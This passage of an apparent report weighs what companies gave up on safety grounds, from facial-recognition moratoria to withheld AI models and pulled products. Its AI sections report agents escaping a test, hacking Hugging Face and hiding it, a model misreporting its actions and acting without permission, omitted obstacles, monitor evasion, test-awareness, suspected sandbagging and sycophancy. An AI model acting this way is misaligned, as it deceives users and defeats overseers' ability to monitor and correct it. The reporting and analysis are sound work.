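A company may ask for a national law for a good reason, such as wanting to behave well without losing business to rivals who don't, or for a bad one, such as wanting mild rules in place before stricter ones arrive. Smith gave the first reason, warning that the country would be no better off if all the responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stance". That is also an argument for staying in the business. The ACLU accused Microsoft of the second, because it supported a California bill that the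 ACLU believed would expand police and corporate surveillance. Microsoft could have had both motives, and its promise would have helped with either.

No regulator or court forced any of the three to act, so legally they were as free to choose as CVS was. But Amazon faced much more public anger than CVS had, and resisting it to keep a customer that paid $7 a month would have made little commercial sense.

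The timing was better than in most of the earlier cases. Deputies and public defenders in Washington County both said in 2019 that nobody there had challenged an arrest over a mistaken match. Amazon therefore stopped because of a danger that tests had revealed, rather than a known injury from its own product. But it took two years and a national crisis for Amazon to stop, and acting on a prediction is much easier when it costs so little.

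### What became of the promises

In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Congress never passed the policing bill, so Amazon could have used the end of the moratorium's first year as an excuse to resume sales. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still contain the moratorium in its narrow form, with an exception for finding missing people.

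The moratorium's scope is unclear. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had disclosed Project Tyr, an FBI project using Rekognition. The FBI was customising the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. Rekognition has many features that don't involve faces, and Amazon insisted that nothing in the disclosure broke the moratorium. But neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI could use Rekognition to search for faces.

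Amazon's terms suggest that the moratorium doesn't cover every investigator. They require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to publish a description of how they use facial recognition, and they cite an FBI statement as an example. That example would be an odd choice if "police departments" included the FBI. A former employee has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

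Of the three companies, Microsoft has kept its promise best and gave up the least by making it. It has tightened its rules since 2020. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition. Biometric Update reported that by May 2024 its rules barred police anywhere in the world from using one of its services for live recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. Its terms in 2025 still "strictly prohibited" use by or for US police departments. But in 2023 its website had defined the ban as covering "state or local police", which leaves out federal agencies.

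IBM returned to police work two months after the letter. In August 2020, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, signed a £7 million contract with the company for a platform to search law enforcement databases. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that the platform would use the Police National Database's biometric algorithm to find matches.

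A much larger contract followed in June 2023. The Home Office's award notice (2023) describes a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The last of the platform's five stages is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The contract's corrected value is £54.7 million over an initial five years, or about £11 million a year.

IBM's spokesman told Wilding, for *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment because the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which police would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. This argument has some merit, since comparing one suspect's photograph with a database is different from scanning everyone who walks down a street. The notice also describes a platform that hosts matching software, which need not be IBM's own.

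In September 2020, though, IBM had taken a stricter position, describing systems that compare one face with many as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" or other abuses. The Home Office platform is one of these systems. IBM arguably kept to the wording of its promise while returning to the kind of work it had warned about. The Home Office received two bids, so another supplier might well have built the platform if IBM had stayed out. But this was the first sizeable contract that the promise gave IBM a reason to refuse, and IBM took it.

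### Whether police use fell

The Washington County Sheriff's Office ended its facial recognition programme on the day of Amazon's announcement, citing the concerns of the community and of Amazon (*Sheriff's Office Ends Facial Recognition Program*, 2020). That probably stopped more than 1,000 searches a year.

Most other police forces lost nothing when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, because they bought facial recognition from lesser-known companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec. NEC and Clearview announced in June 2020 that they would continue to serve the police. The withdrawal therefore left hardly any gap in the market, and the remaining companies kept growing.

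Clearview's growth is the easiest to follow. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) summarised findings that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American agencies had run searches. Two years later, Gizmodo's *Cops Used Creepy Clearview AI a Million Times, CEO Says* reported that at least 2,400 agencies were using it and had run nearly a million searches. The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* then put the number of searches at 2 million. If both figures are running totals, police ran about a million searches in roughly a year, equal to the combined searches of a thousand forces like Washington County's. The numbers come from Clearview, which benefits from looking popular, but police use clearly grew.

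Federal agencies have also been buying facial recognition. By February 2026 Clearview had a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement and a new agreement with Customs and Border Protection, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* describes about five projects that the FBI started in 2025 to generate leads from suggested facial matches and other data, four of which were already in use. Some of the apparent increase may be better record-keeping, since the FBI had used facial recognition for years before it listed any in its inventory.

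Clearview also poses a greater danger to privacy than the system Amazon switched off in Oregon. Washington County's deputies searched photographs of people booked into the county jail. Clearview collects images from the public internet and had more than 60 billion by 2026, so its searches can turn up people who have never been arrested.

Police might have used the technology even more if Amazon had stayed. Rekognition was so cheap and easy to set up that a single programmer in one Oregon county had it working in under three weeks, and the county's chief public defender worried that other forces would try it for that reason. Without Amazon's moratorium, thousands of small departments might have bought it alongside or instead of Clearview. The companies' decisions may therefore have had some effect, but it is hard to argue that they reduced total police use when the remaining suppliers were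 expanding so fast.

### Effects on law and norms

The companies' decisions may have mattered more as an argument for restricting facial recognition. In 2019 Amazon's executives argued that a new technology should not be banned just because someone might misuse it, but a year later Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition software. Pete Fussey, a sociologist who studied the London police's facial recognition trials, thought IBM's letter would make it harder to dismiss regulation as anti-innovation. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid announced in July 2020 that it had stopped using facial recognition in its shops, though the protests and press attention might have led it to do so without IBM's or Amazon's example.

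By May 2021 nearly 20 American cities and towns had banned government use of facial recognition, and a handful of states had strictly limited police use. The companies can't take much credit for these laws. San Francisco's ban came a year before IBM's letter, and Crockford and Takei describe Amazon and Microsoft as "playing catch-up" with a movement that had been growing for years. Meanwhile, Microsoft was lobbying for rules that civil rights groups often opposed.

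The national law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for would have done far more than their own restrictions, because it could also have bound Clearview, NEC and the FBI, just as the FDA's labelling rule bound every tampon manufacturer. When Amazon withdrew, Washington County's deputies were free to find another supplier. City bans prevent this kind of switching, but only on a small scale.

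## Which AI models have developers declined to release, and at what cost?

AI developers have held back at least four notable models over safety, and each time the public got that model or a comparable one within about a year. The clearest refusal to sell came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it misreporting its own actions and acting without permission. The decision probably cost OpenAI less than 1% of a year's sales, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Developers can also keep using a model they refuse to sell, which preserves some of its value but also leaves some of the danger.

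### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, and declined to publish the full version. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, cited the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI no revenue because it had nothing on sale in 2019. The delay also did little to limit access to the technology, since two graduate students had built their own copy by August with about $50,000 of computing.

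People were still arguing in 2025 over whether OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was justified. Critics say it was a false alarm that made a harmless model famous and taught the public to ignore later warnings. Defenders reply that OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong, and that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. The decision was reasonable for the reasons defenders give, but critics are right that it brought OpenAI a lot of attention without losing it any sales.

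Anthropic may have given up much more revenue by holding back its first Claude model. The company trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what the most capable models could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023.

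Nobody can measure how much revenue Anthropic lost by letting ChatGPT launch first. The Information reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $1.6 billion by the end of 2023, when Anthropic's was around $100 million. If an earlier launch would have brought Anthropic a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI, the delay cost it $160 million a year, which is more than it was earning. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic can't have known it was giving up that much, and an early Claude might have failed.

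### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, models that work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026). The AI publication Transformer reported that hundreds of agents took part. Similar incidents occurred at Anthropic.

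In August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it tightened security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks. The slowdown was brief, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Later that month it disclosed that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then paused training its most advanced models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quoted the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

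OpenAI had been preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for an October launch in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. In tests, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using external tools and services when this might be unsafe. For example, an agent with both faults that was asked to tidy a shared folder might delete a colleague's files and then report that it had only renamed them. The faults are worse together, because a user who is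 misled about the damage can't undo it.

OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain presented the decision for the company. No government or court ordered it, but OpenAI was under pressure. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. The company's agents had hacked another firm two months earlier, so launching a model that had done badly on honesty would have been awkward. Customers who gave the model access to their email and files might also have discovered the problem.

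Outside scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision but objected to leaving it to OpenAI. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed tests, but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules, and complained that the companies' talk of slowing down had changed little.

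Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated OpenAI's decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But carmakers have sold cars with known defects, such as the Pinto, so OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before launch. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

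### How the successor compares

On the day of the cancellation, it was unclear whether OpenAI had abandoned the model or only postponed it. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of future models. Gangwar noted that the company could still launch GPT-6.1 Astra later. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

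The replacement seems to have fixed only part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than lying about an action, but both mislead the user about what the agent did.

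Good results are also harder to trust if the model can tell that it is being tested. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's detailed report on the model's risks, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better at evading monitors in some tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove its cause.

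### What the cancellation cost OpenAI

The revenue OpenAI gave up depends on how much extra business GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in, and for how long. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and ChatGPT subscribers paid the same fee in October as before. The company lost only the customers who would have joined, upgraded or stayed for the newer model, and some usage by software developers, who pay by the token (a fragment of a word). GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million tokens the model generates.

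A rough formula is

forgone revenue = u × R × t/365

where R is annual sales, u is the percentage by which the new model would have raised them, and t is the number of days customers had to wait for a replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 47 days after the start of October and 17 days after its end, so t is between 17 and 47. The dollar figures below assume annual sales of $50 billion.

| Extra sales from GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch at the end of October | Launch at the start of October |
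|---|---|---|
| 2% | $47 million (0.1% of annual sales) | $129 million (0.3%) |
| 5% | $116 million (0.2%) | $322 million (0.6%) |
| 10% | $233 million (0.5%) | $644 million (1.3%) |

A 10% increase seems high for an update that would have come only a month or two after GPT-6 Astra, and it might even have been zero. OpenAI reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra had brought a similar saving, some customers would have spent less on the same work.

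These estimates suggest that OpenAI gave up a smaller share of its sales than CVS did with tobacco (1.6%) or Johnson & Johnson with the first Tylenol recall (2%). They leave out any customers who moved to a rival in October and never came back, as well as the pause in training. The pause may have cost more than the cancelled launch because it could delay every later model.

### Why GPT-6 Astra went on sale

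Less than four weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which also had serious safety problems. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which precautions dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

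In response to the rating, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly during testing, monitored its work, and required it to pass an alignment check before staff could use it. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company first released the model only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

GPT-6 Astra was also harder to supervise than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. To catch misbehaviour, OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. GPT-6 Astra could do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that, with no written reasoning, it could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. It was also better at controlling what it did write. When OpenAI's researchers told it to perform badly without being noticed,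 it succeeded.

OpenAI argued that the model was nevertheless better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged the model about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The evidence that it could evade monitoring came mostly from tests in which researchers had told it to try. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools.

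Transformer called the release of GPT-6 Astra irresponsible, arguing that OpenAI's best evidence for the model's good behaviour was unreliable. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. In the AI Security Institute's simulation of that summer's incidents, the model wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Two OpenAI employees publicly expressed concern, and one of them, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, feared that the model was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks.

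The simulation may overstate the danger, because the model often considered that the environment might not be real. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated, then acted outside their limits in the real world. Transformer's criticism is persuasive on the evidence, but it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was more dangerous than the model it replaced.

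OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which scored worse on behaviour than its predecessor, but sold GPT-6 Astra, which scored better than its predecessor, although its scores were harder to trust. These decisions suggest that, in practice, OpenAI's standard was whether a model scored better than the one before it. Under that standard, OpenAI would catch a model that misbehaves openly in tests but might release one that misbehaves only when unobserved.

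The commercial stakes also differed. GPT-6 Astra was the start of a new generation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Withholding it would have been expensive, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, was an update to a model already on sale, so withholding it was cheap. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the August slowdown shows that the company would accept some delay to its flagship.

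### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general sale. It supplied the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The restriction lasted about two months for models of this class. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw it, then let it return on 1 July. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the June release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

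By the formula above, a two-month delay in releasing a model that would have raised sales by 5% costs 0.8% of annual sales. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than GPT-6.1 Astra, so the increase might have been much larger. If it was 20%, Anthropic gave up 3.3% of annual sales, about the same share as the lower estimate for Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx. Any fees from the selected organisations would reduce that figure, as would a shortage of computing power, because Anthropic then couldn't have served every customer anyway.

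### Whether the announcements are marketing

Critics say developers advertise a model by calling it too dangerous to release. Customers and investors hear that the developer has a more powerful model than its rivals, and outsiders can't easily check that claim without using the model. Critics raised the same suspicion about GPT-2 in 2019.

Epoch AI, a research group, partly supported Anthropic in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, meaning to work out how to use them in an attack. That jump came about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. A model that is much better only at exploiting flaws is still dangerous, because attackers can use it on flaws that are already public but that many companies have yet to fix.

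The restriction therefore had practical value, whatever publicity it brought. If other developers were following the trend, Anthropic led them by about seven months, and it kept its model from the general public for the first two months. This gave defenders a useful but short head start, which Fable 5's safeguards may have extended.

The accusation that withholding a model is marketing fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI sells agents that act on a customer's behalf, and it announced that its newest one misreported its own actions. That was poor advertising for the agent, although it may have made the company look responsible just before a White House meeting.

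Publicity can offset some of the revenue a company loses by withholding a model. If announcing Mythos Preview won Anthropic new business customers, the company gave up less than its lost sales suggest, though that would not show that it invented the danger. CVS may similarly have recovered its lost tobacco revenue through its benefits business.

### Why a withheld model is not like an unsold drug

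After Merck withdrew Vioxx, it earned nothing from the drug, and the pills it collected could not hurt anyone. But a developer that withholds an AI model still has a working model, which its staff can use to help build the next one.

As a made-up example, suppose a developer has 3,000 technical staff who cost $1 million each a year, and a withheld model makes them 10% more productive. Internal use is then worth $300 million a year, or $39 million over 47 days. If it also brings the next model forward by two weeks, and that model raises annual sales of $50 billion by 5%, the earlier release is worth another $96 million. Together these gains would offset about 40% of the $322 million in the middle row of the table above.

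How much danger remains after a developer limits a model's release depends on the source of the danger. The main worry about Mythos Preview was that criminals or hostile governments would use it to break into computer systems. A restricted release prevents most of that, provided nobody steals the model. GPT-6.1 Astra raised concern about the model's own conduct, which is also a danger during internal use. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer was involved.

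Jain acknowledged this in September, telling reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The alignment check OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra is a sensible precaution for the same reason. But a company can set a lower standard for models used by its own staff than for models it releases to the public. Internal use is safer in some respects, because the developer can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers, and few employees will be trying to misuse the model.

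Outsiders also learn less about a model that never goes on sale. OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, and Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute also tested the model. Most of the evidence critics used against OpenAI came from those documents. When a developer cancels a launch, it has less reason to publish such a report or invite outside testers, even though its own staff may still use the model.

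### The five tests

| | GPT-2 | First Claude | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No revenue | Unknown, possibly large for a start-up | Perhaps 1–3% of annual sales, before any offsetting gains | Probably under 1% of annual sales |
| Freedom of choice | High | High | High | Fairly high, but under public pressure |
| Timing | Before any known harm | Before any known harm | Before general sale | Before launch, but after other OpenAI agents had hacked a company |
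| Duration | Nine months | Up to a year | About two months | Up to seven weeks before a successor |
| Effect on the danger | Small | Delayed a commercial race by a few months at most | Gave defenders a head start | Protected customers, but not against internal accidents |

The developers acted earlier than most of the older companies. Johnson & Johnson, Procter & Gamble and Merck all acted after their products had been linked to deaths or serious illness, while the developers acted on tests and predictions. They could do so partly because acting cost them little. Merck could not have fixed Vioxx quickly, but an AI developer can usually retrain a faulty model, add safeguards or replace it within months, and most customers will keep paying for the old one in the meantime.

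No developer in these four cases had to choose between safety and a large, permanent loss. Delaying the first Claude may have cost Anthropic a great deal in hindsight, but the company had no sales to protect when it decided to wait.

### Models that may never be safe to sell

Developers may face a harder choice about releasing future models. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening.

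Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they can't show what share of the staff agrees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Employees' fears about a model still in development also don't show that the company has decided to withhold it.

Both companies had already publicly acknowledged the underlying problem. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in a blog post that warned of models improving themselves. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would not let its ability to monitor models decline "beyond a certain level" and would stop scaling up until it had regained enough confidence. He did not specify the level, and Transformer asked what it could be if GPT-6 Astra had not already reached it.

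If the worried employees are right, delays of a few weeks will no longer be enough, and withholding models will cost developers much more. By the same formula, if a model would have raised annual sales by 20%, a developer that withheld it for a full year would lose that 20%, compared with the 11% at most that Merck gave up. The developer would also have a strong incentive to make up the loss by using the model internally, where its agents could still cause accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

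## When have AI companies pulled products or turned away customers over safety?

AI companies have pulled products or turned away customers over safety several times since 2025, but only one of these decisions clearly risked a large loss. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though the government had threatened to blacklist it. OpenAI lost almost nothing by reversing a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats only after families had sued it. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026 to comply with an order.

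### How a developer pulls a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or remove it for every customer within about a day. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these options into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks certain people or groups, or serves only an approved list | Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party |
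| Frequency limits | Caps how much anyone can use the model in a given time | Character.AI limited teenagers' chat time in the weeks before its ban |
| Capability limits | Filters dangerous answers or removes features | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model |
| Use restrictions | Forbids certain applications | Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons |
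| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power or destroys it | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

A developer can combine these, as in a rollback, where it replaces a faulty version with an earlier one so the service keeps running. None of the options works once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone has stolen them, because anyone with a copy can then run the model.

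Pulling a model gets harder the longer it has been available. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few businesses relied on either model by then. Shutting down a model that thousands of companies have built into their software also breaks those companies' products, which could cause deaths in some industries.

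The developer also loses sales during the outage. Some customers will move permanently to a rival, whose model may have the same fault, and others may have contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping an older model ready as a substitute and writing emergency withdrawals into contracts. They also mention a shared fund to compensate a developer that has to pull a model, like the funds shipowners use to cover one another's large losses. Any of these would reduce the cost of pulling a model, so the decision would take less courage.

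### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised could harm their mental health. The company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

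By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The rollback cost OpenAI almost nothing. Subscribers paid the same fee for the earlier version, which they had been using a week before. OpenAI may have lost a little usage, because people who tried the update in a small trial had liked it. But by the end of the weekend other users were complaining loudly, and keeping the update would have hurt both users and the business.

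OpenAI had faced a harder choice before the launch, when some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

In 2025 the company was using tests for deception mainly to track progress. It promised to block future launches over dishonest or unreliable behaviour, even if it could not measure the problem precisely. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later, partly over dishonesty, is consistent with that promise.

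The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the restored version was probably still somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Some of the suits concerned the deaths of young users. Lawmakers were also pressing the company to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

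Nobody had ordered the ban, so it was voluntary in the way that most product recalls are. But any teenager who kept chatting could have led to a lawsuit, and the company may have judged that these users were no longer worth the risk.

The amount of use Character.AI lost is unknown. Dataconomy (2025) reported, without giving a figure, that use by under-18s had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, which included limits on romantic dialogue and reminders of time spent on the site. The ban therefore reduced use by less than it would have a year earlier. The company also tried to keep its teenage users by offering other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

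In a made-up example where teenagers were 10% of users and each brought in half as much money as an adult, they would provide about 5% of revenue. If the new features kept a third of that, the ban would cost the company 3.5% of its revenue, twice the share that CVS gave up by dropping tobacco. The true figure could easily be much lower, because teenagers have little money to spend on subscriptions.

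Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, almost a year after the ban. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) noted the lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The ban may have contributed by shrinking the audience, but nobody can tell how much without figures for users, revenue and legal costs. If the lawsuits were the main cause, the company's mistake was acting too late, because a ban does not remove existing legal claims.

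The ban protects only teenagers the company can identify. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 can keep chatting, and one who moves to another companion app may be no safer there.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's business. It says it was the first frontier AI developer to put models on the US government's classified networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

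Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to reconstruct what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

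In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each prohibition. He wrote that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable. His objection on reliability is an ordinary product-safety judgement, like a manufacturer's refusal to sell a part for a use it can't withstand.

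Amodei objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds. He warned that AI could combine scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life. American agencies can legally buy such records without a warrant, so a contract that allows any lawful use would also allow them to use AI in this way.

The government was pushing Anthropic to sell, whereas in most of the other cases regulators, customers or campaigners were pushing the firm to stop selling. The government had threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it power over private industry in the name of national defense. Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received the "supply chain risk" label. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was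 a danger to national security and invoking the Act implied that it was essential.

The government carried out much of what it had threatened. *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, which also ended the $200 million contract. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

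### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic sued, and its executives estimated the damage in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the finance chief, Krishna Rao, who estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone. He said the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars". If Anthropic's sales for the year were $40 billion, a $500 million loss would be 1.3% of them and a $3 billion loss would be 7.5%.

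The lower figure is more reliable, because Anthropic wanted a judge to block the order and so had every reason to stress the harm. Amodei (2026) was more reassuring to customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, telling them that the label affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and that the vast majority of them could carry on as before.

The two statements are compatible, though. Rao's estimate allowed for customers who might read the government's orders more broadly than the law required, and Hegseth had also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. By September the company was saying the label had cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

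These figures include only losses. Some customers and employees may have gained respect for Anthropic because it refused, but no one has quantified that.

Anthropic also claims to have given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei does not say what period the figure covers or how the company calculated it. The decision is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up revenue for safety, because he presents it mainly as a way to protect America's lead in AI, and a smaller Chinese AI industry would also mean less competition for Anthropic.

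### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Tom's Hardware described the agreement's conditions as functionally identical to those Anthropic had wanted, but the written terms were looser.

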